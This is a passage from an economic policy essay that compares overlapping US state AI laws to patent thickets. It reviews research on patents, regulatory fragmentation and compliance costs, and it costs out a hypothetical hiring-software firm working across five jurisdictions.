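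The state frontier laws interfere much less with safety work. If a developer fixes a dangerous fault and the fix substantially modifies the model, California requires a new transparency report by the time the developer releases the modified model, and New York will too. The developer doesn't have to wait for anyone to approve the fix. The San Francisco company with the hospital scan reader might need new FDA clearance if a similar fix significantly changed how the reader worked. Hospitals would then have to keep using the faulty version, or stop using the reader, until the FDA decided.

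## What research on patent thickets found

Most AI rules are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, but economists have studied patents for decades. A patent owner can refuse permission to use an invention, so if blocking by many parties does serious harm anywhere, it should show up in patents. The research found harm, but only in some industries and between some kinds of firm, and less of it than people feared in the late 1990s.

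### What Heller, Eisenberg and Shapiro predicted

When Heller and Eisenberg wrote their 1998 article, universities and companies had begun to patent genes, laboratory animals and other research tools. A company that wanted to sell a test for several inherited diseases might need a licence for each gene. Heller and Eisenberg predicted that collecting the licences could cost so much that the company would drop the test, even though every patent owner would have earned something from it.

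In *Navigating the Patent Thicket*, the economist Carl Shapiro (2001) saw the same danger in computer chips, software and the internet. He compared research to a pyramid whose builders need permission from everyone who laid an earlier block. He traced the analysis to Antoine Augustin Cournot, who showed in 1838 that brass costs more when one monopolist sells copper and another sells zinc than when a single firm sells both. The two monopolists also earn less, as do the separate owners in Buchanan and Yoon's parking lot.

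Shapiro thought companies could do little about a related problem, called hold-up. Suppose a chip designer could avoid a patent by spending $1 million on a different design before production starts. If the patent office grants the patent only after the factory is running, the change might cost $100 million. The patent owner can then demand almost that much by threatening to seek a court order stopping production. Shapiro expected some firms to avoid products that carried this risk, though he didn't measure how many did. He also admitted that research was moving at an impressive pace.

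### What scientists said about patents

John Walsh, Ashish Arora and Wesley Cohen interviewed 70 people at drug companies, biotechnology firms and universities for a chapter of *Patents in the Knowledge-Based Economy* (2003). Companies told them that a new product might involve hundreds of patents but usually needed licences for only a handful. They heard of only one project that a firm had ended because the combined royalties were too high. Eisenberg (2008), in *Noncompliance, Nonenforcement, Nonproblem?*, reviewed this and later studies to check her own prediction.

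Walsh, Cohen and Charlene Cho then surveyed 414 biomedical researchers at universities, government laboratories and nonprofit institutions. Only 5% regularly checked for patents that might cover their work, and only 32 knew that their recent research used something patented. Of those 32, Eisenberg reports, 24 asked the owner for permission, four changed their approach and five lost more than a month. Nobody gave up a line of research. Walsh, Cohen and Cho also surveyed 93 scientists who studied three heavily patented proteins, where a thicket should cause the most trouble. About 3% had stopped a project in the previous two years because of a patent.

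The scientists had much more trouble getting physical materials, such as cells or mice, from other laboratories. In the main survey, 19% said that their latest request had failed. Each year about one scientist in 14 abandoned a project because another academic had not supplied a material. Patents are one possible reason, and scientists' competition for recognition is another. Cohen and Walsh (2008) note in *Real Impediments to Academic Biomedical Research* that people worried about this competition before academic patents were common.

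Eisenberg explains the difference by who has to act first, which she calls the "burden of inertia". A scientist can use a patented method without telling anyone. The owner then has to find out and sue, which is seldom worth the expense against a university laboratory. But a scientist who needs a special mouse has to persuade its owner to send one. If negotiating is slow and costly, scientists use the patented method anyway but don't get the mouse.

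These surveys only partly test the 1998 prediction, which was mainly about products, because most of the people surveyed were academics. In German interviews that Eisenberg also reviews, companies and laboratories said a product could bear one to three licences, but that more and more products needed seven or more. A survey about current projects also misses those that never began. The American patent attorneys in the 2003 interviews said they checked for patents very early, and that too many patents could be a "show stopper" at that stage.

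### Scientific papers and human genes

Scientists may not know why their colleagues stopped working on a subject, so some economists studied behaviour instead of opinions. In *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?*, Murray and Stern (2005) examined 340 articles published in *Nature Biotechnology* between 1997 and 1999. For 169 of them, the patent office later granted a patent on the same discovery, on average about three years after publication, so other scientists could read and use these discoveries for some time before the patents were granted.

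Murray and Stern compared citations to each article before and after the patent grant, adjusting for the article's age and the trend among similar articles. After the grant, citations fell 9 to 17% below the expected level, so an article on course for 20 citations in a year would lose two or three. In the published version (2007), the drop was about 10 to 20%.

This seems to conflict with scientists' reports that they ignore patents. Perhaps the few who do pay attention moved to other subjects, or owners became less willing to share materials once they had a patent. Murray and Stern are cautious about the cause. Their study also measures the effect of one owner getting one patent, not the effect of a thicket.

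Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, found a larger effect in human genes. Around 2000, a company called Celera was racing the publicly funded Human Genome Project to read the human genome. Celera controlled access to the genes it read first until the public project had read them too, which took up to two years. Williams found that this control reduced later research and product development on those genes by 20 to 30%, and that the loss persisted after the genes became free to use.

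A 2011 post on a patent-law blog, *Heidi Williams*, points out that Celera's control came from contracts, not patents, though many people cited that result against gene patents. Williams and Bhaven Sampat later studied the patents themselves in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), which linked the genes named in successful and unsuccessful patent applications to later research and commercial investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable than other genes even before anyone patented them, so a simple comparison of the two would mislead.

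Sampat and Williams compared genes in patent applications that succeeded with genes in applications that failed. They also used the fact that some patent examiners grant more patents than others, so whether a gene is patented depends partly on which examiner happens to review the application. Ouellette (2015) singles out this second method in *Sampat & Williams on the Effect of Gene Patents on Follow-on Innovation*. With both methods, they found that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later innovation.

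Eisenberg's burden of inertia may explain why Celera's contracts did harm and gene patents apparently did not. Scientists had to accept Celera's terms before they could use its data, but they could work on a patented gene until somebody objected. The two studies also differ in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

### What happened when judges struck down patents

The widest test, which covers many industries, is Galasso and Schankerman's 2015 article *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*. It examines what happens to later inventions when a court cancels a patent. Galasso and Schankerman collected 1,357 decisions on patent validity, made between 1983 and 2008 by the appeals court that hears all American patent cases. The court struck down at least part of the patent in 39% of them.

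For each patent, the researchers counted how often other owners' patents cited it in the five years after the court's decision. Inventors must cite relevant earlier patents even if a court has cancelled them, so the count is a rough guide to how many people were building on the idea.

A simple comparison of cancelled and surviving patents shows almost no difference in later citations, but that comparison is unreliable. If a technology suddenly becomes more valuable, more people build on it and its owner also spends more on defending the patent. Surviving patents would then attract many citations for reasons unrelated to the court's decision.

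A computer randomly assigns three judges to each case, and two votes decide it. The judge toughest on patents voted to cancel them about 76% of the time, and the most lenient about 24%. Suppose the three judges vote to cancel in 30%, 40% and 50% of their other cases. If they vote independently, the chance that all three vote to cancel is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6%, and the chance that exactly two do is 29%. The patent therefore has a 35% chance of cancellation before the judges consider the case. Galasso and Schankerman used this number, which does not depend on the value of the technology, to separate the effect of cancellation from the effects of other factors.

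Cancelling a patent raised later citations by about 50% on average. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 3% to 121%. A simpler version of the method put the increase above 200%, so the direction is more certain than the size. The increase began only after two years, which suggests that it reflected new research and not just publicity from the court case. There was no increase for patents more than 15 years old, which had little time left to block anyone.

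The average conceals large differences between fields. Converted into percentages, the estimates from their main comparison of fields are:

| Field | Change in later citations | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical instruments and biotechnology | +320% | Yes |
| Electronics | +203% | Yes |
| Computers and communications | +178% | Yes |
| Drugs | +26% | No |
| Mechanical | +19% | No |
| Chemicals | −3% | No |

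A phone or a scanner combines many inventions, while a drug usually depends on a few patents. The effect was also large in fields where many firms held the patents, but too small to detect where a few firms held most of them. Both patterns fit the anticommons theory.

Some of the results for individual fields are weak. When Galasso and Schankerman analysed electronics alone, the effect was no longer clear. For drugs, the data fit anything from a 20% fall to a 97% rise, so patents may block some drug research that the study could not detect. The evidence for a difference between the two groups of fields is much stronger. Product records also support it, as FDA applications for related medical devices rose after a patent was cancelled, while clinical trials of related drugs did not clearly change.

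The measurable effect came entirely from patents that large firms owned and small firms wanted to use. Large firms had more than 102 patents from the previous five years, and small firms had about five or fewer. When a large firm lost its patent, citations from small firms rose by about 520%. Small firms made up about half of those citing and large firms about a fifth of the owners, so this increase alone implies an average rise of about 52% (520% × 0.5 × 0.2), close to the overall average. Most of the increase came from small firms that had not been using the idea before.

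Large firms can usually settle with each other because each has patents the other needs, but a small firm has little to trade. The problem is partly an anticommons and partly an imbalance of power. In Buchanan and Yoon's model, removing one of 50 permits lets in only about 2% more cars, so many small fees can't explain a jump this big. Some large owners were probably keeping small firms out altogether, perhaps because the two sides could not agree on what a licence was worth.

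### Why removing a patent can also slow research

Galasso and Schankerman's model shows how such a deal can fail and how a patent can help. Suppose two firms could each spend $6 million to develop the same improvement to an existing machine, but only one can patent it. The improvement is equally likely to be worth $11 million or $7 million, and only the two firms know which.

When nobody owns the original machine, each firm has to worry that the other will also invest. If both do, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth at most $5.5 million, less than the cost. Each firm therefore invests only some of the time. In the model, at least one firm develops an $11 million improvement 99% of the time but a $7 million one only 49% of the time, an average of about 74%.

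If someone has patented the machine, the owner can license a single firm and end the race. But the owner doesn't know what the improvement is worth. The firm would always accept a fee of $1 million. It would accept $5 million only when the improvement is worth $11 million, which is half the time. The higher fee still brings in more on average, $2.5 million, so the owner asks for it. When the firm refuses, nobody develops the improvement. The patent therefore cuts the chance of development from 74% to 50%. If the owner knew the improvement's value, they could always set a fee the firm would accept, and the patent would raise the chance to 100%.

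The study doesn't show that abolishing patents would increase innovation. The few patents that reach the appeals court are unusually valuable, and Galasso and Schankerman expect them to block more innovation than ordinary patents do. The inventors also did their research hoping for a patent, which a court removed only later. Without that hope, some would have kept their methods secret or never started. Galasso and Schankerman recommend making it easier to license patents in the fields where patents block innovation, rather than weakening patents everywhere.

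### How industries got out of thickets

Companies found several ways to deal with patent thickets. One is the cross-licence, in which two firms let each other use their patents, sometimes with a payment from the firm whose patents are weaker. Intel and IBM licensed each other most of their patents, including ones they had yet to obtain. Shapiro, who had worked for Intel, thought this let engineers design chips without fear of a lawsuit. He acknowledged that a firm might innovate less if its rival could copy the result, but considered this a minor problem in the chip industry. Cross-licences don't help a newcomer without patents, which fits Galasso and Schankerman's findings.

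In a patent pool, several owners offer their patents as one package at one price. This lowers the total price if a manufacturer needs every patent, but if it could have chosen between two of them, pooling removes the competition that kept their prices low. American aircraft makers formed a pool in 1917. In the 1990s, eight companies and Columbia University pooled the patents that a manufacturer needed for MPEG-2, a way of compressing video. The Justice Department approved the pool, partly because an independent expert would check that each patent was essential.

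The Federal Trade Commission saw that danger in a patent pool formed by Summit and VISX, which made lasers for eye surgery. It said they had stopped competing and shared the proceeds whenever a surgeon used either firm's laser. The companies replied that each held patents that blocked the other. They settled in 1998 and later dissolved the pool.

Even a pool of patents that really do block each other may slow innovation. The economists Ryan Lampe and Petra Moser studied the first American patent pool, which sewing-machine makers ran from 1856 to 1877. They measured innovation by the number of patents and by how many stitches a machine could sew in a minute. They found that it slowed for both members and outsiders once the pool began, and recovered only after the pool ended. One pool in one industry is limited evidence, but it shows that ending a legal stalemate does not always increase innovation.

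Standards bodies work on the problem before products exist. For example, a body that sets modem standards typically makes its members promise to license any essential patent on "fair, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory" terms. Many bodies don't define a fair price because they fear a price-fixing case. Shapiro warns that this vagueness makes hold-up possible again, because a patent owner can demand a high price after everyone has adopted the standard.

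Academic biologists mostly ignored patents, and they could do so as long as the owners tolerated it. One owner that didn't was DuPont, which held the rights to the Oncomouse, a mouse that Harvard scientists had engineered to develop cancer. DuPont demanded a share in later discoveries and the right to review scientists' papers. Eisenberg suggests that DuPont, a chemical company, cared less than drug firms did about its reputation among biologists. The federal health research agencies eventually negotiated terms with DuPont that let their scientists use the mouse for noncommercial work.

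### What carries over to AI rules

Most patents that could in theory have stopped a project did not, so the number of AI laws, like the number of patents, is weak evidence of obstruction. It is more useful to ask whether a company needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a product. If officials are overworked, the San Francisco company's scan reader has to wait for FDA clearance, but its chat app stays on sale because the FTC would first have to find a false claim and bring a case.

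The burden of a rule can also shift to other people without any change in the rule itself. Eisenberg describes how courts held commercial copy shops liable for photocopying textbook chapters. Many shops then refused to print a professor's course materials without proof of permission, so professors had to get licences, a requirement that publishers had seldom enforced against them. If hospitals similarly refused to buy any AI product until its maker proved that it complied with every state's rules, reporting laws would work more like permit requirements.

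Quietly tolerating violations is a poor remedy for overlapping AI rules. Colorado's attorney general could promise not to enforce the 2024 act, but nobody can make that promise for all fifty states. One ambitious prosecutor could end the tolerance, as DuPont did for researchers using the OncoMouse when it enforced its patent rights. Ignoring a rule also does more harm when the rule protects someone.

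The Justice Department's test for patent pools is a better guide to when permissions should be combined. Combining them helps when a company needs all of them, but merging two regulators that independently look for the same fault removes the second chance to catch it, which is the benefit Landau described. This is another reason for regulators to share forms and timetables but make their own judgements about safety.

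### Where the comparison with patents breaks down

A patent owner earns nothing by refusing everyone, so it usually has a reason to make a deal. Regulators have less reason to agree, because they aren't allowed to sell exemptions, and an official who approves a product gains little if it succeeds and may be blamed if it hurts someone. Companies can also buy patents or merge with their owners, but they can't buy the power to regulate from a state like Illinois. So a regulator that can block a product could be harder to get past than a patent owner, which is why it matters that few AI rules give regulators that power.

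Regulators sometimes grant permission in exchange for promises, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic in June 2026. The timing also resembled the hold-up Shapiro described, because customers were already using the models when the order came. State laws seldom surprise companies like this, because legislatures publish them and usually delay the date they take effect.

Patents and regulations differ most in whom they protect. If a patent owner and a phone maker agree on a price, both expect to gain, and customers usually get a phone they would not otherwise have had. If Illinois could sell a company permission to offer a therapy chatbot, both might be pleased with the price, but a patient who got bad advice would have had no part in the deal. Laws against selling exemptions exist partly to protect such patients.

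If a court struck down an AI rule and companies then released 50% more products, researchers would also need to know how many people the extra products harmed. Galasso and Schankerman could treat a similar rise in citations as a sign that a patent had been blocking useful work. Court cases could one day provide such a test for AI rules, because many federal courts assign judges by lot. Colorado's 2024 act never took effect, so it can't be tested this way.

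## What overlapping rules cost, and which firms bear it

Overlapping rules can cost a company money even if none of them can stop its product, because someone has to read each rule, fill in each form and keep track of changes to both. Economists have measured this cost across American industry, though not yet for AI. The figures that lobbyists and officials quote for AI laws mostly measure the cost of strict rules rather than overlapping ones.

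### Counting the agencies behind each company

The main evidence comes from *Regulatory Fragmentation* (Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova, 2025), published in the *Journal of Finance*. The researchers first used a computer program to sort text from the Federal Register, the daily publication in which federal agencies print their proposed rules, final rules and notices. The program divided the text from 1994 to 2019 into 100 topics by finding words that tend to appear together. For example, the researchers labelled one topic endangered species because its words included "habitat", "species" and "threatened".

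For each topic and year, they calculated each agency's share of the text, then subtracted the sum of the squared shares from 1. A topic covered by only one agency scores 0, and a topic that two agencies share equally scores 0.5. If the Federal Reserve wrote 95% of the text on a topic and the Securities and Exchange Commission wrote 5%, the score would be 1 − (0.95² + 0.05²), or about 0.1, because the second agency wrote so little. Rules on investment companies had one of the lowest average scores, 0.34, and freedom of information had the highest, 0.95.

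The researchers then used each company's annual report to judge which topics mattered to it. If half of a company's report was about a topic that scored 0.4 and half was about one that scored 0.9, the company would score 0.65. They calculated this for 60,573 company-years, each covering one listed company in one year. The average was about 0.81, roughly what a company would score if five agencies shared each of its topics equally.

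Finally, they compared each company with itself in other years and with others in its industry in the same year. They allowed for the company's size, the number of topics it dealt with and the amount of regulation on those topics. An earlier draft, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova's *Regulatory Fragmentation* (2022), has the detailed results. The table converts them into the change that follows when a company's score rises by 0.027. That is one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, and slightly less than the increase when a company goes from five equally active agencies to six.

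| Outcome | Change in the following year |
|---|---|
| Overhead costs | Up by 1.3% of the company's assets (average: 27%) |
| Productivity | Down 1.4% |
| Return on assets | Down 0.9 percentage points |
| Sales growth | Down 4.4 percentage points (average: 11%) |
| Asset growth | Down 5.2 percentage points (average: 12%) |

The productivity result is only weakly significant, and the growth results look too large to come from paperwork alone. They imply that adding a sixth agency cuts a typical company's sales growth by more than a third. When the researchers left out companies whose assets had changed by more than a fifth in a year, the effect on sales growth fell by nearly half. Some of that drop is to be expected, because those companies have the biggest swings in growth. The effect on overheads is the more robust finding, because it fell by only about a fifth.

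More overlap also meant fewer competitors. After the same rise in its score, a company had 0.67 fewer newly listed rivals the next year and 6.1 fewer rivals in total. The median company had 26 rivals. The published article adds that small companies especially became more likely to leave their industry. These companies did not necessarily fail, since the draft counted a company as leaving if it had moved to another line of business and was still trading on the stock market.

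### Why inconsistency costs more than redundancy

Redundant rules mostly take up staff time, but inconsistent rules can also change what a company builds and when. Suppose two agencies require a factory to report its pollution. If they ask for the same figures on different forms, a clerk can copy the numbers across. If one asks for the daily peak and the other for the yearly average, the factory may need two ways of measuring. If one also requires a filter that the other's rules seem to forbid, the managers may put off building anything until they know which rule applies.

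Kalmenovitz and colleagues tested this with documents that several agencies wrote together, about a fifth of the total. Agencies that draft a rule jointly are unlikely to contradict each other, so any remaining cost should come mostly from redundancy. For companies that dealt mainly with topics covered by these joint documents, the effect of overlap was 21% smaller on overheads, 34% smaller on asset growth and 47% smaller on return on assets.

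The researchers' draft only partly supports their conclusion that inconsistency matters more than redundancy. Joint drafting by agencies made no clear difference to the effects on sales growth or productivity, and it left about four-fifths of the extra overhead in place, which suggests that duplication alone is expensive too. Agencies also write rules jointly much more in some industries than in others, so the comparison may partly reflect differences between industries such as banking and manufacturing. For AI, the findings suggest that a shared incident form would help but would leave much of the cost of having several regulators.

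Companies that faced more overlap spent less on lobbying, by roughly $160,000 a year for the same rise in score. The researchers attribute this to companies getting less for their money when they can't tell which agency to lobby. This supports Camacho and Glicksman's point that several regulators are harder for an industry to control than one. Part of what companies lose from overlap may therefore be influence, which the public has no reason to restore.

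Overlap seems to grow partly because officials gain from it. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that federal employees were more likely to be promoted when their agency moved into topics outside its main expertise. Their incentives evidently differ from those of Buzbee's Ohio legislator, who gains nothing from tackling a shared problem.

The study is a limited guide to AI rules. It covers only federal agencies, and a company can't escape their rules by leaving one state, as it sometimes can with state laws. It covers only publicly traded companies, so even its small firms are bigger than most start-ups, and it ends before the first frontier AI laws. It also measures overlap by counting words, so an agency that can refuse a permit counts the same as one that announces a meeting if their documents are equally long. Finally, it doesn't measure what the public gained from a second agency, such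 as protection from the faults that Landau hoped it would catch.

### Separating strict rules from overlapping ones

The cost of overlap is what a company would save if one regulator imposed all the duties that several now impose, with one form and one set of definitions. What the company would still pay is the cost of the duties themselves. Preemption that kept the duties would save only the cost of overlap, while repeal would save both.

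The best-known estimate for AI fails this test. CCIA, the technology trade group, calculated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue. The calculation starts with a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI would raise the country's output by 1.5% by 2035. On a projected economy of $43.9 trillion, that is $659 billion in 2035 alone. CCIA multiplies this increase by 17.3%, the share it assumes the federal government would collect in tax, then repeats the calculation for each earlier year and adds up the results.

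But the 1.5% is Penn Wharton's forecast of everything AI will add to the economy. CCIA credits all of it to preemption, which assumes AI would add nothing while state laws stayed in force. CCIA's own report contradicts that assumption by saying that American workers who use AI were already 15% more productive in 2025, when no federal law had preempted state AI laws. The same method would give $56 billion in tax revenue if state laws reduced AI's benefit by a tenth, and less than $6 billion if they reduced it by a hundredth.

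The other $39 billion comes from cheaper government contracts. CCIA expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years. It assumes uniform rules would raise contractors' use of AI by 20% and multiplies this by the 15% productivity gain to get a 3% saving. It offers no evidence for the 20%, which is the only number in the calculation that depends on state laws.

Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the total at up to $269 billion, using a higher productivity gain (25%) and a lower forecast of AI's effect on the economy. The total later more than doubled because CCIA chose a higher forecast. Neither calculation measures how much state laws slow the use of AI. CCIA also describes the problem as both inconsistency between states and heavy burdens in particular states, so its figure would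 combine the costs of overlapping rules and strict ones even if the assumptions were sound.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, published a different estimate. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) took a forecast of what Colorado's 2024 AI act would do to that state and extended it to the whole country. The United States would lose 92,000 jobs in one version, and up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output by 2030 in another. The second estimate is larger mainly because it includes a 1% cut in productivity as well as slower investment in AI by small firms.

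In Crenshaw and Richards's scenario, every state has the same law, so a company would face no inconsistency. They call the result the cost of the patchwork, but they have in effect estimated the cost of a single national rulebook as strict as Colorado's. Nobody can compare the forecast with what happened, because Colorado repealed its act before it took effect.

### California's official figures

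California has the most detailed official estimate. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) expected its rules on automated decisions, cybersecurity audits and privacy risk assessments to cost 52,326 businesses $3.5 billion in the first year and about $1.0 billion in each later year. Cybersecurity audits made up $2.1 billion of the first-year cost, and the rules on automated decisions $0.8 billion, or less than a quarter, according to CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce. People often quote such totals as the cost of regulating AI, even though they can include the cost of other rules.

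In May 2025 the agency narrowed the rules, and their projected cost over ten years fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). The whole reduction came from requiring less of firms, since the number of regulators did not change.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* estimates that a small business would pay $6,058 to $38,225 at the start and $16,377 a year after that. A typical business would pay $20,431 a year. These amounts don't fit the official statewide total of $4.8 billion very well. If all 52,326 businesses paid $16,377 to $20,431 a year for ten years, they would spend $8.6 billion to $10.7 billion, about twice that total. Perhaps many businesses will have to meet only some of the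 requirements, or perhaps the agency calculated the per-business amounts before it narrowed the rules.

The official form has a line for extra costs from differences between state and federal rules. The agency entered "none" because no comparable federal rules existed. So the $4.8 billion estimate covers only the cost of California's duties. It doesn't measure what a business would save if other states adopted the same rules, or lose if they adopted different ones.

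The agency estimates the benefits at $282 billion over the same ten years, nearly 60 times the cost. IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules* explains that most of this would come from cybersecurity audits and risk assessments reducing crime. The estimated yearly benefit rises from $1 billion in 2028 to $111 billion in 2037, so the total depends heavily on the most distant years. It deserves about as much caution as CCIA's estimate, and it gives little support to the rules on automated decisions.

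### What small firms say they would do

The Chamber also surveyed small businesses, and Crenshaw and Richards report that 65% were concerned about the cost of lawsuits and compliance if state and local AI laws conflicted. A third said they would use less AI if they faced rules like those in Colorado and California, and another fifth said they would be less likely to use it at all.

The worry is probably real, and owners know more than economists about what distracts them, but they can answer a question about a burdensome law without checking whether it applies to them. Crenshaw and Richards imagine a coffee shop owner who thinks twice about using AI to expand into another state. California's privacy rules would cover few coffee shops, because they apply to businesses that have revenue above about $28 million or meet another test, such as handling a great many people's data. The question about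 Colorado and California also concerned strict rules as much as overlapping ones, so it can't show how many owners would worry less under one equally strict national law.

An owner who gives up a useful tool without realizing that the law exempts the business loses as much as if the law had applied. Clearer official guidance would prevent this more easily than repealing the law.

### A hiring tool in five jurisdictions

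No published estimate isolates the cost of overlap in AI rules, so a hypothetical example may help. A company with 20 employees and $2 million in annual revenue makes software that ranks job applicants, and sells it to employers in Colorado, California, Illinois, Texas and New York City.

Colorado places the most paperwork on the company itself. From January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires the company to give each employer a description of the software's intended uses, known harmful uses, limits and types of training data, and instructions for monitoring it and for human review. The company must also tell employers about important updates and keep records for three years. Employers must tell applicants about the software before using it and, if they reject someone, explain the software's role within 30 days.

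California's rules on automated decisions also apply from January 2027, but only where software makes the decision without human involvement. The employer must assess the privacy risks, notify applicants in advance and let them either opt out or appeal to a person. To do this, it will need information from the software company. From April 2028 it must also submit risk assessments to the state, according to Mondaq's *CPPA adopts ADMT, cybersecurity and risk assessment regulations*.

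Illinois requires employers to tell applicants that they use AI in hiring. New York City requires a yearly independent bias audit of the hiring tool, a public summary of the results, and notice to applicants at least ten business days before an employer uses the tool. Texas forbids building or using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, but it requires no documents from private employers or their software suppliers.

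One version of the software can satisfy all five jurisdictions, and none of them has to approve it. New York City comes closest to a veto because employers can't use the software without a recent audit. But any qualified independent auditor can do the audit, so no official can hold out for a better deal.

The table shows what the company might spend in the first year. It assumes $150 an hour for staff time, $500 an hour for outside lawyers and $20,000 for the audit, which the company buys so that each customer doesn't have to buy its own. Real prices vary widely.

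| Document or task | Where the company can use it | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|
| Technical file: uses, limits, training data, instructions | Everywhere | $12,000 |
| The company's own bias tests | Everywhere | $9,000 |
| Change log and update notices | Everywhere | $3,000 |
| Guide to human review | Colorado and California | $3,000 |
| Facts for employers' risk assessments | California | $4,500 |
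| Model letter explaining a rejection | Colorado | $3,000 |
| Independent bias audit | New York City | $20,000 |
| Model notices to applicants | A separate version for each place except Texas | $6,000 |
| Legal advice | Separate advice for each of the five | $25,000 |
| **Total** | | **$85,500** |

The company can reuse the documents that describe its product, because the product is the same everywhere. New York's auditor can use a change log written for Colorado to see which version to test. The company has to write the guide to human review more carefully. Colorado wants a trained reviewer who looks at the underlying evidence and doesn't simply accept the software's answer. The California Privacy Protection Agency wants one who knows how to interpret the output and has the authority to change the decision. A guide that meets both descriptions will work in both states. Coblentz, a law firm,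 advises businesses to check whether they can adapt their existing assessments to California's criteria.

Documents for applicants are harder to reuse, because each jurisdiction decides what applicants must be told and when. California, however, lets an employer cover several tools in one notice and include it in the privacy notice applicants already receive. Legal advice is the least reusable, because someone has to read each jurisdiction's law, even in Texas, which requires no paperwork.

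Suppose that a single national law imposed all the same duties. The company would need one notice to applicants instead of four and advice on one law instead of five. Its costs would fall by $24,500, to $61,000. Overlap would account for about 29% of the original cost, and the duties themselves for the rest. Dropping New York City's audit would save $20,000, nearly as much as merging five sets of rules into one.

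The result depends on how much paperwork the company can reuse. If each of the four jurisdictions that require paperwork demanded its own version of the shared documents, the total cost would rise to $160,500, and overlap would account for $99,500 of it, or 62%. A state can therefore save companies a lot of money by accepting documents written for another state, even if it keeps every duty in its own law.

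### Whether overlap protects large firms

The first-year bill of $85,500 is 4.3% of the small company's revenue. A rival with $200 million in revenue would need roughly the same documents, which would cost 0.04% of its revenue. Fixed costs like these are the main reason to expect overlapping rules to help large firms. An employer nervous about five sets of rules may also prefer a well-known supplier that can promise to pay if something goes wrong, even if the smaller company has followed all the rules.

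Something like this happened after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and their outside suppliers of services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the law took effect, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so supplier concentration rose by 17%, and companies owned by Google and Facebook gained share.

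By the end of 2018 most of the change had faded, though it lasted in advertising, the field that regulators watched most closely. Another group of economists studied apps in Google's store and found that about a third of them disappeared after the GDPR and that the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the lost apps had few users, but a new app's success is hard to predict, so some apps that never appeared might have become popular.

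The GDPR is a poor example of overlap, though critics of state AI laws often cite it, because it replaced differing national laws with one text for the whole EU. Small suppliers lost ground under it because it was demanding and customers were unsure what it allowed. A strict federal AI law could hurt small suppliers in the United States in the same way.

Other research on regulation and firm size has mixed findings. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates that compliance work made up between 1.34% and 3.33% of an average firm's wage bill from 2002 to 2014. In an earlier version of the paper, the share peaked at workplaces with around 500 employees. Very small businesses may escape many rules through exemptions or by ignoring them, so a growing firm could face the heaviest burden for its size just when it starts to compete seriously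 with the leading firms.

The economists Bailey and Thomas found that federal regulation slowed hiring more in small firms than in large ones. They add that large firms may lobby for regulation to raise their rivals' costs. But Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok, who used much the same data on federal rules, found that regulation explained little of the long decline in new American businesses. Both studies concern the amount of regulation. Only Kalmenovitz and colleagues separated the amount of regulation from the number of agencies, and their results on new rivals and small firms are the best evidence that overlap itself protects incumbents.

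OpenAI and CCIA, whose members include some of the largest technology companies, are lobbying to replace state AI laws with a federal one, so it is difficult to argue that they see the current overlap as an advantage. If overlapping rules reliably protected large companies, those companies should want to keep them. OpenAI and CCIA's members may dislike the cost of the current rules, or they may expect a federal law to be weaker or to keep small rivals out just as well at a lower cost to themselves.

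### Fewer takeovers

Overlap also affects whether large companies buy small ones. In *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Iftekhar Hasan and three other finance professors report that a one-standard-deviation rise in federal overlap made a company about 21.7% less likely to become a takeover target. If a company normally had a 5% chance of a takeover in a given year, for example, its chance would fall to about 3.9%. The effect was stronger when the buyer and the target were in different states, where the buyer may also have to deal with more than one state's rules.

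The researchers think buyers stay away partly because they can't tell what the target is worth. Companies with more overlapping regulators had less predictable profits, and analysts disagreed more about their earnings. The takeovers that did happen pleased investors more than usual, perhaps because only buyers with a good reason persisted.

To test whether overlap was the cause, the researchers looked at what happened when overlap fell after Donald Trump first took office in 2017. Companies that had faced the most overlap became more likely to be targets than similar companies that had faced less. This is suggestive, but the new administration also cut regulation, and looser rules could make a company more attractive even if the same number of agencies regulated it.

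Fewer takeovers could help or hurt competition in AI. A large developer that can't easily buy a promising start-up may have to compete with it. But investors often back start-ups in the hope of selling them to larger companies. If such sales become less likely, investors may offer less early funding, and some start-ups will never get going. The study measures the takeovers that did not happen, so it doesn't show how many more independent competitors survived as a result.

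### Size thresholds

Legislatures can protect small firms by exempting them, without preemption. The frontier laws in California and New York already do much of this through thresholds for computing power and revenue. Training a model large enough to be covered takes tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing, so the hiring-tool company would have no obligations under either law unless it trained its own model on that scale.

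The claim that overlap protects incumbents is weakest for frontier laws, because their costs fall mostly on incumbents and a small rival that stays below the thresholds gains a slight advantage. The cost of crossing a threshold should also do little to discourage a company from growing. If the extra duties cost $2 million a year, a developer that had just passed the two states' $500 million revenue threshold would pay 0.4% of its revenue.

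The thresholds for counting as a large company differ, though. A company with $100 million in revenue that had spent $1 billion on AI over three years would count as large under the FRONTIER Act, the House bill, but as small in California and New York. The federal government would require it to provide a plan for managing catastrophic risk, but neither state would. That is simpler than providing three different plans, but the company would still need a lawyer to work out which rules apply.

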